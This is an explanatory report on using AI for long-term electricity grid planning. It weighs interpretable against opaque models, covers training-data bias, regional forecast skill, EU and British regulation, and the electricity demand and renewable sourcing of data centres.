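Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, gave an example from Texas in Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*. To find out where new customers could connect, engineers would test more than 1,000 locations against 4,000 possible equipment failures and ten daily demand patterns, in five-minute steps. These roughly 10 billion calculations would take 20 years with ordinary methods. The team expects GridFM to finish them in two months, or in ten days if it reaches the project's target speed.

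The Texas example uses only ten days of demand, so its speed is used to test locations and failures rather than future climates. Planners could use the same speed to test more weather years, but they would still need to supply the weather data and decide what to build.

PJM and the utility Duke Energy say AI is already helping them with a more routine task, streamlining parts of the process for connecting new power plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. Gil says 80% to 90% of connection applications contain deficiencies, and that software that helps developers correct them before applying could let the engineering studies start up to a year sooner.

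## Rules on transparency and training bias

The UN University scientists propose that regulators "classify opaque deep learning models as severe operational hazards" and make domain-informed AI an enforceable standard that long-term grid plans have to meet before approval. In its press release, United Nations University links the two rules by applying the standard to "transparent, domain-informed AI models". The scientists also want safeguards against bias from training.

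The proposal does not define "opaque" or specify what a hazard label would entail. The label could mean a ban, a licence requirement or a warning on the first page of a planning study, and these would affect utilities very differently.

### Interpretable models and later explanations

A person can follow an interpretable model directly from its inputs to its output. Take this invented formula for a region's hourly demand in megawatts:

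$$\text{demand}=9{,}000+300\,\max(T-20,\,0)+400\,W$$

*T* is the temperature in °C, and *W* is 1 on working days and 0 on other days. At 35 °C on a Wednesday, the formula gives 13,900 megawatts. An engineer new to the formula can check the calculation and see the riskiest assumption, which is that each extra degree adds 300 megawatts however hot it gets.

Analysts can make such a model more flexible by replacing each term with a curve fitted to the data:

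$$\hat{y}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots$$

This is a generalised additive model. An engineer can print each curve and see, for instance, that the temperature curve goes flat above 38 °C. The drawback is that each input acts separately. If humidity increases the use of air conditioning only on hot days, the analyst has to think of that and add a term for the combination.

Nobody can read a deep neural network in this way, so analysts explain it after training. One method is permutation importance. The analyst measures the network's error on test data, shuffles one input at random among the hours, and measures the error again:

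$$I_j=\text{error with input } j \text{ shuffled}-\text{original error}$$

Suppose a network's typical error is 200 megawatts. Shuffling the temperatures raises it to 1,500, and shuffling the wind speeds raises it to 210. The network relies on temperature and hardly uses wind speed. But these numbers don't show whether its predictions keep rising on very hot days or level off, which is what a planner most needs to know. They can also mislead when two inputs carry similar information. If the analyst shuffles only the temperature in the city centre, the network may still be able to use the temperature at the airport, and vice versa, so both will look unimportant.

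### Readable models or tested ones?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation can't match a black box in every case, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which. For a grid planner, the wrong cases could be the hottest days of the year.

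Rudin also argued that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, because simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. Her best-known example is a short list of rules, using age, sex and criminal record, that predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as a proprietary program used in American courts. Electricity demand models fit her description well because they use only a handful of weather variables. Her argument applies less directly to climate emulators, which take in thousands of values from a global grid, although pattern scaling tied with a large neural network on the ClimateBench test.

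To support their demand for interpretability, the UN University scientists cite a different 2019 paper, by McGovern and colleagues. It is a guide to explaining trained models, including deep neural networks, with examples from tornado and hail prediction. McGovern and colleagues write that machine learning's reputation as a black box has held back its use in meteorology, but their remedy is to examine how the models work. A regulator could reasonably cite the same paper as a reason to allow deep learning that comes with good explanations.

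Also in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that accuracy shown in careful trials can justify relying on a medical AI system, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Weather forecasting offers a similar example. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a deep learning model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), AIFS is clearly better at forecasting sunlight at the ground and wind at 100 metres, which matter most to solar and wind operators, but it predicts too little moderate and heavy rain. Researchers found this by comparing forecasts with data, without having to read the network's parameters. A grid operator that rejected AIFS for being opaque would have to schedule its reserves using worse forecasts.

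London's argument depends on having a trial, but nobody can run one for a projection of 2045. A readable mechanism therefore matters more in long-term planning, because it is one of the few things a planner can check in advance.

The UN University scientists write that operators need "absolute clarity" before they act on automated alerts. Experiments give limited support to the idea that transparency helps people use AI well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked thousands of volunteers to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who saw a simple, transparent model were better at guessing what it would predict, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, and found no significant benefit from explanations. Trained operators know their own grid far better than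 volunteers know the property market, so explanations may help them more. Regulators should test whether they do in a simulated control room before requiring explanations.

### Does the hazard class cover climate emulators?

The UN University scientists also want infrastructure managers to use climate emulators in official capacity planning. Several of the leading emulators and related tools are deep neural networks, and the easiest to understand provide the least detail.

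| Tool | Can a person follow it? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scaling | Yes | Yearly averages |
| NeuralGCM | Partly, since physical equations move the air | Sequences of weather on a coarse grid |
| ACE2.5 | No | Daily weather on a grid of about 100 km |
| Sup3rCC | No | Hourly weather on a 4 km grid |

In the brief, United Nations University contrasts domain-informed AI with "other deep learning approaches", which would seem to rule out most of this table.

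The scientists could avoid the contradiction in two ways. They mention system alerts and "physical infrastructure interventions" in the same passage as the hazard class, so they may have meant the class only for software that helps to run the grid. The label would then not apply to emulators, but emulators would still have to meet the "strict transparency rules" that the scientists attach to the planning standard. Alternatively, a deep network might no longer count as opaque once its developer has explained it. Nearly any network could then qualify, since permutation importance works on all of them.

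The rule also depends more on the type of software than on how easy the software is to understand. Renee Obringer's large ensembles of decision trees would fall outside the hazard class because they are not deep learning, although they are also hard to understand. A regulator could avoid arguing over labels by asking what people will use a model for and what happens if it is wrong.

### Control rooms and planning offices

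Control room operators have minutes or seconds to act, and a wrong command can disconnect a city. In August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio control room stopped working, and the operators did not realise this for more than an hour while power lines failed. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software was conventional code that programmers could read line by line, but they still needed weeks to find the fault. A warning that the alarms had failed would have helped the operators more than an explanation of how the alarms worked.

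Engineers can also make an opaque controller safer without making it readable. Donti (2025), in *Advancing AI for Energy Applications*, lists safety, robustness and physical feasibility as requirements for AI in energy because the systems are safety-critical. Interpretability appears separately, for reasons such as regulation and public accountability. One way to meet the safety requirement is to build operating limits into a layer of the network, as in the stricter physics-informed models. In a simple version, the network proposes an action *û*, and a final layer replaces it with the closest action in the set *S* of safe ones:

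$$u=\arg\min_{v\in S}\ \lVert v-\hat{u}\rVert^2$$

If the network's command would discharge a battery at 60 megawatts through a connection that can carry 50, the layer reduces the command to 50. Engineers can prove that this limit holds for every input without understanding the rest of the network, if they have defined the safe set correctly.

Controllers can cause problems together even if each one is transparent. Energy Systems Catapult, a British research organisation, warns in *AI risks for energy networks* that algorithms with conflicting aims could cause oscillations, and that an error in one could start a chain reaction. For example, ten thousand home batteries might all follow the same rule to charge when the price falls below a certain level. The rule is easy to understand, but demand would jump when they all started charging at once.

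Planning studies take months, so engineers have time to rerun them with a different model, compare the results with past decades and answer objections before construction begins. One strange output therefore does little harm. A consistent error, such as underestimating every hot summer, is more dangerous because a region could be short of power for years before anyone traced the cause.

Energy companies seem to want explanations for these slow decisions too. In July 2026, Ofgem, the British energy regulator, held an exercise on using AI to decide on investments in critical infrastructure. According to its *AI Reg Lab* (2026), the participants concluded that companies should not base major investments on a recommendation that nobody can explain or challenge. These were the participants' views, not Ofgem's policy.

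Software that controls grid equipment and software used for planning should have different rules. Control software needs hard limits, a tested backup and an alarm that signals when it fails. In planning, people have time to review the results, so a regulator can reasonably require an interpretable model for comparison and results that outsiders can reproduce.

### How bias gets into training data

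Many AI weather models and emulators learn from reanalysis. *MAUSAM* (2025), a test of AI forecasts during the South Asian monsoon, describes how ECMWF trained AIFS on reanalysis for 1979 to 2018 and then on its more recent operational data. In its simplest form, a reanalysis combines a weather model's first guess, *x_b*, with a measurement, *y*:

$$x=x_b+K\,(y-x_b)\qquad\qquad K=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_o^2}$$

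Here *σ_b* and *σ_o* are the typical errors of the guess and the measurement. Suppose the true temperature is 41 °C and the guess is 38 °C, with typical errors of 2 °C for the guess and 1 °C for the thermometer. *K* is then 0.8, and the reanalysis gives 40.4 °C near the weather station. Far from any station, it stays close to 38 °C. An AI model trained on these data learns to predict about 38 °C there, and a test against the same reanalysis will not reveal the error. The World Meteorological Organization has estimated the density of Africa's land stations at about an eighth of its recommended minimum, so such errors are more likely to go uncorrected there.

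New stations can also create false trends. If the first guess is always 1 °C too cool and a station opens in 1990, the reanalysis there warms by 0.8 °C in 1990 even though the weather has not changed. A climate emulator could wrongly learn the jump as part of the response to carbon dioxide.

Demand records have a different gap. A meter measures the electricity people receive, which is less than they want whenever supply runs short:

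$$y=\min(d,\,s)$$

Here *d* is what customers would use and *s* is what the grid can deliver. Suppose a town would use 30 megawatts at 30 °C and 50 at 38 °C, but its line can carry only 30. The meter reads 30 at both temperatures, and a model trained on the readings learns that heat has no effect on demand. If the planner leaves the line as it is, the records for the next plan will contain the same error. Roughly 700 million people have no electricity, and their needs do not appear in these records. Outage logs can be just as incomplete, for example where a utility learns of faults only when customers phone.

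Obringer's American studies largely avoid this problem because nearly every household in those cities has a steady supply. A ministry that copied the method in a country with regular power cuts would underestimate demand. If it knew when electricity was rationed, it could partly correct the error by training the model to treat each reading from those hours as a minimum, such as "at least 30 megawatts".

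The UN University scientists ask that AI algorithms include "sufficient guardrails" against training bias. Software can flag places with little data, but it cannot replace missing measurements, such as temperatures that nobody recorded. In some countries, installing a weather station or an outage logger may reduce bias more than any change to the algorithm.

### Regional differences in forecast accuracy

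Weather forecasts are already much better in rich countries. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) cites Linsenmeier and Shrader's finding that temperature forecasts seven days ahead in high-income countries were more accurate than forecasts one day ahead in low-income ones. It also cites a comparison of AIFS with ECMWF's physics-based model in which wealthier and more densely populated regions gained most from the switch to AI.

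*SAFE* (2025) seems to contradict this. It compared several AI weather models by country income and found a bias against high-income countries that grew as the forecasts looked further ahead. The difference may come from the choice of measure, because *SAFE* used raw errors. Many rich countries lie in the middle latitudes, where temperatures change a lot from day to day, so even a useful forecast can be a few degrees off. In the tropics, a forecaster can get a small error just by predicting the seasonal average. A fairer measure compares the error *E* with the normal spread of the weather, *σ*:

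$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{E^2}{\sigma^2}$$

An error of 3 °C gives a skill of 0.75 where temperatures typically vary by 6 °C, but an error of 1.5 °C gives a skill of zero where they typically vary by 1.5 °C. A regulator who asks for errors by region should therefore ask for skill as well.

*AIFS-SUBS* (2026) tested an AI model's forecasts for the third week ahead. The forecasts had some skill across most of the globe, but for temperature the skill was negative in parts of the deep tropics, meaning that long-run averages would have been more accurate there. The sample was short, and the researchers advise caution.

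Local measurements can reduce these gaps. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared AIFS with the physics-based model at weather stations in three regions. Before correction, the physics-based model was ahead in all three. The researchers then corrected both models statistically. In a common version of one method they used, the analyst fits a normal distribution for each station:

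$$\mathcal{N}\bigl(a+b\,\bar{x},\ c+d\,s^2\bigr)$$

Here *x̄* is the average of a set of forecasts for the same day, *s*² is their variance, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* come from the station's past forecasts and measurements. For example, if a valley town is usually 2 °C hotter than forecast, the correction turns a forecast of 33 °C into 35 °C. After correction, AIFS was ahead in the tropics for every forecast length, although the difference between the models was not significant at more than 70% of all stations.

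The correction takes little computing but needs records from a weather station, which many poor regions lack. Wind farm developers get around this by putting up a mast for a year or so and using its readings to correct decades of reanalysis for that site. A ministry could do the same where it plans to build. This would improve its climate projections as well as its forecasts, because both have to start from an accurate picture of local weather.

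### The EU AI Act and electricity

The "high-risk" class in the EU's AI Act works differently from the hazard class, although it looks like a model for it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), an AI system used in electricity supply is high-risk only if it is a safety component, meaning that it directly protects people or equipment from physical harm. The company using it must also be designated as critical by its government. The Commission excludes systems that only inform decisions or improve efficiency. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page illustrates the distinction with examples.

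| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasts imbalances between supply and demand every 15 minutes | No |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No |

The top two rows differ only slightly, so a utility could have trouble telling which one describes its software. The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but it leaves out systems that make these forecasts because their link to physical harm is indirect.

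Long-term planning tools are not among the examples, and they almost certainly fall outside the class because they are further from causing physical harm than any of the forecasts. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can also count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose. A planning model would be hard to fit even into that definition, because engineers and regulators make many decisions between its output and a blackout.

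The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their data, check it for bias, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the output clear enough for users to interpret. It does not require an interpretable model, even for these systems, and a deep neural network can meet all of these conditions.

The obligations also do not start to apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that systems in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private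 grid company that installs an opaque monitoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the obligations.

### Guidance in North America and Britain

NERC, the North American reliability body, has mostly offered advice on AI. It published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarised for its members. In *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, it told the US Department of Energy how AI could support reliability. NERC's binding standards apply to a utility whatever software it uses. Under its extreme-weather standard, for example, planners can use any method that shows whether the network stays within its limits.

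Grid operators are already pursuing AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists uses for machine learning in operating and planning the Texas grid, including systems that would recommend actions to operators at critical moments. American planners also face transparency requirements that apply whether or not they use AI. In many states, consumer groups and other parties to a planning case can demand the utility's data and calculations, and a utility that could not explain its demand forecast would have a hard time defending it.

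Britain's regulator is more specific. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) starts from the position that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", and accepts that companies can use black boxes successfully if they allow for the extra uncertainty. Ofgem advises them to:

- compare AI with traditional alternatives before choosing it
- check its output against reliable data or expert knowledge
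- record the weaknesses of the training data
- consider using AI forecasts together with conventional ones

Ofgem prefers to judge outcomes because detailed rules would have to anticipate every eventuality in a fast-changing technology.

The weakness of this approach is that the guidance is voluntary, and companies pushed to keep it flexible. During the consultation on the first edition, the trade association Energy UK (2025) asked Ofgem to replace "should be" with "could be" in its good practice. Among other things, it complained about a line that expected companies to appoint an AI officer. In the 2026 edition, Ofgem suggests only that companies consider the benefits of having one. Ofgem has not settled how companies should prove that their AI works. In June 2026 it asked them how they check AI tools in areas including network planning, according to SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for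 input on AI* (2026).

### What an enforceable standard could test

Neither the EU's high-risk class nor these guidelines give regulators a test for the models used to make a 20-year grid plan. The UN University scientists rightly identify this gap but do not propose a test. Such a test could draw on faults that researchers have already found in similar models.

| Check | What the planner does | Fault it could reveal |
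|---|---|---|
| Simple rival | Runs an interpretable model on the same unseen data | Complexity that adds no accuracy |
| Held-out extremes | Trains on cooler years and predicts the hottest | Predictions that level off in extreme heat |
| One cause at a time | Changes carbon dioxide and sea temperature separately | Shortcuts like the one in ACE2 |
| Spread between years | Compares simulated variation with observed variation | Too few extreme years |
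| Error by region | Tests at weather stations left out of the training | Bias where data are sparse |
| Independent rerun | Gives outsiders the data and code | Mistakes the planner has missed |

The choice of held-out data can greatly change a model's score. In the six invented summer months, electricity use rose from 200 kWh per person at 24 °C to 330 at 34 °C. If an analyst leaves out the 26 °C month and trains a decision tree with one split on the other five, the tree predicts the missing month exactly. If the analyst leaves out the 34 °C month instead, the tree predicts 285 kWh, which is 14% too low. Random cross-validation mostly produces tests of the first, easier kind.

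Rudin suggested a simple alternative, which is to require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. That would be much easier to enforce than a ban. If a neural network predicts peak demand no better than a formula that fits on one page, the regulator can ask the utility to use the formula. If the network does much better, the utility has a good reason to use it and the regulator has evidence for allowing it.

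Pass marks should depend on how an error would affect the plan. In PJM's plan for the year starting in June 2027, a forecast peak that was 0.7% too low would have been enough to hide a shortage. An error of that size would hardly matter in a region with plenty of spare capacity. Utilities would have to keep some data confidential, such as the location of critical equipment, but they could give those data to the regulator and publish the weather data, the code and the errors.

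The checks can only rule out models that fail on evidence available today, so passing them would not prove that a projection for 2045 is right. This is a good reason to repeat the checks at each review of the plan.

The checks also work for models that contain no AI, whereas the UN University scientists would make domain-informed AI itself the standard. That standard could backfire. In Europe's climate database for grid planning, for example, the only machine-learning component is the hydropower model, which the developers want to improve. If regulators required AI, the database would qualify only because of that model, and replacing it with a better physical model would disqualify the database.

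## The electricity that AI itself uses

The UN University scientists say that data centres "actively destabilize the grids they aim to protect". They therefore want to limit the energy that grid-planning AI uses and to have data centres run "primarily on verifiable renewable energy".

### How fast demand is growing

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption that year at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. They accounted for roughly a twelfth of that year's growth in global demand.

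The IEA's annual outlook, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The agency also expects use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. These figures imply that such centres used about 190 terawatt-hours in 2025, two-fifths of the sector's total, and will use about 580 in 2030, nearly three-fifths of the total.

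This growth has continued even though AI has become more efficient. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but generating video or having an AI system carry out a long series of steps can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Shortages slow the growth more, because developers have to wait for grid connections, transformers and gas turbines. The agency also expects a shortage of memory chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

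### Do data centres destabilise grids?

A steady rise in demand uses up a grid's spare capacity, though it does not make the grid unstable. PJM's planned surplus for the year starting in June 2027 was 1,356 megawatts. With a reserve margin of 20%, eleven 100-megawatt data centres beyond those already in the forecast would use up nearly all of it. PJM could meet that demand by adding power plants, if developers could build them in time.

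Grids often can't keep up with demand from data centres, and the strain is worst where the centres cluster. In September 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) published a paper on the problem, written by an international task force for its energy committee. It notes that developers can build a large data centre in two to five years, while a transmission line often takes more than ten. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households, according to United Nations University's *UN Scientists* (2026), a press release for an earlier report from the same institute. The Irish grid operator stopped approving new connections around Dublin, and the Netherlands has tightened its planning decisions.

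Lists of proposed data centres overstate future electricity demand. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers often apply in several places for one project, and many applications never lead to a data centre. Planners who built for every application would leave customers paying for stranded assets, but they could run short of capacity if they ignored the applications altogether.

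The word "destabilize" best fits a third problem, in which many data centres disconnect at once. On 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Automatic switches tried repeatedly to restore the line, which caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres have backup systems that protect their computers from such dips. After three dips within a minute, many of these systems switch to batteries and generators until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid almost simultaneously, according to NERC's review.

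Supply then exceeded demand, so the frequency rose to 60.047 cycles a second and the voltage rose too. Operators had to bring the voltage back down, but no customers lost power. The lost demand was about 0.9% of PJM's forecast peak. In Ireland, where demand peaks at around 6,000 megawatts, the same loss would be a quarter of the peak and far more dangerous.

Data centres can also disturb a grid while they stay connected. When thousands of processors train a model, they pause and restart in unison. The IEA describes power demand repeatedly swinging by more than half of the servers' rated load within a second. UNECE warns that such swings can have disproportionate effects where renewables supply much of the power, and in extreme cases can lead to cascading failures. Solar panels and most modern wind turbines lack the heavy generators that spin in step with the grid and slow changes in its frequency.

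The UN University scientists are therefore right that data centres can destabilise a grid, though the Virginia incident is evidence of a risk, not of constant harm. Their remedies do not address that risk. A data centre that bought only solar power would have disconnected too, and so would one that used half as much electricity but had the same settings. Regulators could instead require large customers to stay connected through brief voltage dips, reconnect gradually and use batteries to smooth out swings in their demand.

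### How much electricity does grid planning need?

The AI tools that planners use need very little of this electricity. A laptop drawing 50 watts can easily train one of Renee Obringer's tree ensembles within an hour, using 0.05 kilowatt-hours. A neural climate emulator needs more. If a developer trains one on eight 700-watt processors for four days, the processors use

$$8\times0.7\ \text{kW}\times96\ \text{h}\approx540\ \text{kWh}$$

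Generating the Sup3rCC weather dataset took even more electricity. At 24 hours per simulated year, a computer drawing 800 watts would use about 7,700 kilowatt-hours to generate all 400 years. The table compares these estimates with the training and usage figures in United Nations University's June press release and with the IEA's total for the sector. The first three rows exclude cooling, which would typically add 10% to 50%.

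| Task | Electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|
| Training a tree ensemble on a laptop | 0.05 |
| Training a climate emulator on eight processors | 540 |
| Generating all 400 years of Sup3rCC | 7,700 |
| Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 1.3 million |
| Training GPT-4, its 2023 successor | 50 to 70 million |
| Answering ChatGPT prompts for a year | 383 million |
| Running all data centres in 2025 | 485 billion |

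Developers usually train many versions of a model before keeping one. If 500 planning agencies each trained a climate emulator 100 times a year, they would together use 27 million kilowatt-hours a year, about 1/18,000 of the electricity that data centres use. Even running a very large set of grid simulations for a full day on a 20-megawatt supercomputer would use 480,000 kilowatt-hours, a little over a third of the electricity used to train GPT-3.

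AI can also replace calculations that use more energy. Based on the speed comparison by Sup3rCC's developers, a conventional weather model would have used about 2.2 million kilowatt-hours to simulate the same 400 years. A cap that applied only to AI could increase total consumption by pushing planners back to the slower method.

An energy cap on grid-planning AI would therefore save almost nothing, and a strict one could do harm by limiting the simulations that reveal rare, dangerous years. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity to train the emulator costs $54. The planning program described earlier penalizes each megawatt-hour of unmet demand by $10,000, so it would make little sense to risk a shortage to save on training.

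The renewable-energy rule could matter much more, but mainly for companies that have little to do with grid planning. The brief refers to "supporting" data centres, which could mean only those that run software for the grid. But a planning agency typically rents a small share of a large data centre, and the centre's operator cannot send renewable electricity to one customer's processors. In its key messages, the United Nations University applies the rule to the "computational infrastructure of AI" in general. On that reading, the rule is aimed at the companies that run chatbots and rent out computing power.

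Most national regulators have few such companies to regulate. Only 32 countries have AI-specialised data centres, and the United States and China have over 90% of the capacity, according to the institute's June release. A ministry elsewhere could still require renewable supply when it rents computing power, but its purchase would be too small to change how a large data centre gets its electricity.

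### What counts as verifiable renewable energy

The UN University scientists do not define "verifiable renewable energy". Electricity from all power stations mixes in the wires, so nobody can trace it to a particular customer. Companies use certificates instead. A wind or solar farm receives one for each megawatt-hour it generates, and a buyer who claims that megawatt-hour cancels the certificate so that no one else can.

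The result depends on the period over which the buyer has to match certificates with consumption. Let *Lₜ* be a data centre's consumption in hour *t*, and *Rₜ* the renewable output it has bought. The matched shares are

$$\text{yearly: }\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_t R_t}{\sum_t L_t}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{hourly: }\ \frac{\sum_t\min(R_t,L_t)}{\sum_t L_t}$$

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. A 400-megawatt solar farm that averages a quarter of its capacity generates the same amount, so the data centre counts as 100% renewable when use and generation are compared over the whole year. On a typical day, the farm's output rises from zero at dawn to about 314 megawatts at noon and falls back to zero at dusk. It covers all of the data centre's demand for nine and a half hours, part of it for two and a half, and none of it at night. When use and generation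 are compared hour by hour, the renewable share is about 45%.

If "primarily" means more than half, the data centre qualifies under the first method but not the second. Doubling the solar farm would raise the hourly share only to about 47%, because the extra panels would also produce nothing at night. The owner would need batteries or wind power, which is often available at night. Covering every night with batteries alone would take at least 1,300 megawatt-hours of storage and a somewhat larger solar farm to make up for losses, and this would still not be enough for a cloudy week.

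Since 2017, Google has bought as much renewable electricity each year as it uses. But by its own hourly measure, which also counts nuclear power and the clean electricity already on local grids, about two-thirds of its supply was carbon-free in 2024.

The rules for company carbon accounts currently allow yearly matching. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the standard most large companies use, proposed requiring certificates from the same hour as the electricity use and from a grid that could deliver the power to the buyer. A data centre in Virginia could then no longer count power from a wind farm in Texas, whose grid has only weak links to the rest of the country. The consultation closed in January 2026, and the organisation planned to publish the final standard in 2027. Until then, a regulator who wants hourly matching has to write it into the rule.

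### Cost and displacement

Cost is the usual objection to hourly matching. Riepin and Brown (2024) modelled it in European grids and found that buyers could match 90 to 95% of their consumption for a small extra cost. The last few percent were expensive with only wind, solar and batteries, because buyers had to prepare for the longest calm, dark spells. A rule that required, say, 80% hourly matching would avoid most of that expense.

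Amazon and Meta belong to a group of companies that opposes mandatory hourly matching. The group would rather let companies buy clean power wherever it prevents the most emissions. For example, a solar farm that replaces coal power in India may prevent more emissions than one in California, where solar power is already plentiful at midday. That argument is reasonable for the climate, but buying clean power elsewhere doesn't help the grid that serves the data centre.

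A renewable-energy mandate can also shift clean power from other buyers to data centres without adding any. Suppose a city has been buying renewable-energy certificates from a 40-year-old dam, and a data centre buys them instead. The data centre's reported emissions fall and the city's rise, but the dam generates no more electricity. New wind and solar farms can have the same problem. If a region can connect only 1,000 megawatts of them a year, and data centres sign contracts for 400, that leaves only 600 to replace coal.

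Xu and colleagues (2024) modeled the western United States and found that yearly matching did little to reduce emissions in the long run, mostly because the wind and solar farms that companies paid for replaced ones that developers would have built anyway. Hourly matching reduced emissions more because buyers had to pay for batteries and other sources the market would not otherwise have supplied.

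Technology companies say that their contracts help developers finance new projects. These companies signed around 40% of all corporate renewable power contracts in 2025, according to Modern Power Systems. A regulator could separate new supply from reshuffled certificates by counting only plants that opened recently. Ireland's energy regulator took a similar approach in December 2025, when it decided that new data centres must meet at least 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable electricity generated in the country. They must also provide power plants or storage to match the connection they request.

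Elsewhere, the expected fuel mix is far from what the UN University scientists want. Kitson reports that the IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030, and coal nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. Renewables are expected to meet about 70% of the demand in the European Union. Worldwide, data centres' emissions are expected to rise by 70% while their electricity consumption doubles, so emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by less than a fifth.

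Slow grid connections increase gas use. Some American developers plan to build gas plants on site, and the IEA estimates that these could provide 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. A plant that has to work without the grid needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre draws. *Are Data Centers the Villains in the Battle Over Electricity?* (Gordon and Gordon, 2026) points out that gas turbines are also scarce, and that some projects use less efficient ones that put more soot into the local air. A regulator who made grid connections harder to get without also blocking on-site gas plants could increase emissions.

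### Carbon, water and land

The institute's own earlier research complicates the renewable-energy rule. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, its June 2026 report, projects that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. That electricity would have a carbon footprint of 399 million tonnes, a water footprint of 9.3 trillion litres and a land footprint of 14,500 square kilometres. Mir Matin and Kaveh Madani, two of the brief's three authors, also worked on the report.

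The release attributes these totals to AI, but 945 terawatt-hours is the projected consumption of all data centres. AI would use closer to three-fifths of that. The release's carbon figure is also higher than the IEA's, which doesn't reach around 350 million tonnes until 2035. The release's figure implies about 420 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to today's average for the world's grids, so the researchers may have assumed that electricity will get only slightly cleaner by 2030.

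Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint of electricity by 70% on average, but multiplies its water footprint by more than 30 and its land footprint by 100, according to United Nations University. Because most countries count bioenergy as renewable, a data centre could meet the September rule by burning crops from a region that is short of water. A data centre that ran on nuclear power would fail the rule despite very low emissions. Wind and solar power need little water, so a regulator could avoid the problem by listing the sources it accepts or by setting limits on all three footprints.

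UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the June report's call for disclosure. On 23 June 2026 he launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative, which asks AI companies to publish their carbon, water and land footprints and to power all their data centres with renewables by 2030, according to United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). The renewables goal goes further than the brief's call for "primarily" renewable power, but it is voluntary.

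Disclosure would help grid planners even if no company changed its power supply. The institute estimates that data centres used 448 terawatt-hours in 2025, 8% less than the IEA's figure. Researchers have to rely on estimates because many operators do not publish their consumption. Besides a site's yearly footprint, planners need to know its peak demand, how fast that demand changes and when the site will open. UNECE calls the lack of such information a key operational risk and recommends standard reports and real-time data.

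### Data centres as a help to the grid

Data centres could also make a grid easier to run. Suppose a region is short of capacity for 15 hours a year, and a company asks to connect a 100-megawatt data centre. Serving it in those hours would take another 100 megawatts of backup turbines, which would cost $10 million a year at $100,000 per megawatt. If the data centre stopped drawing power from the grid for those 15 hours, the region would not need the extra turbines, and the data centre would lose 0.17% of its running time.

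The lost work would probably cost less than the turbines. If a processor and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts and rent for $3 an hour, each megawatt-hour of computing earns about $2,100. Losing 100 megawatts of computing for fifteen hours would then cost the owner about $3.2 million. The owner could lose less by postponing the training of a model, moving work to another region or running on batteries.

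Norris and colleagues (2025), at Duke University, estimated that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made when demand is highest. They did not model the limits of transmission lines, so the real figure is probably lower, especially where data centres cluster. In 2025, Google agreed with two American utilities to reduce some of its machine-learning work when electricity demand is high.

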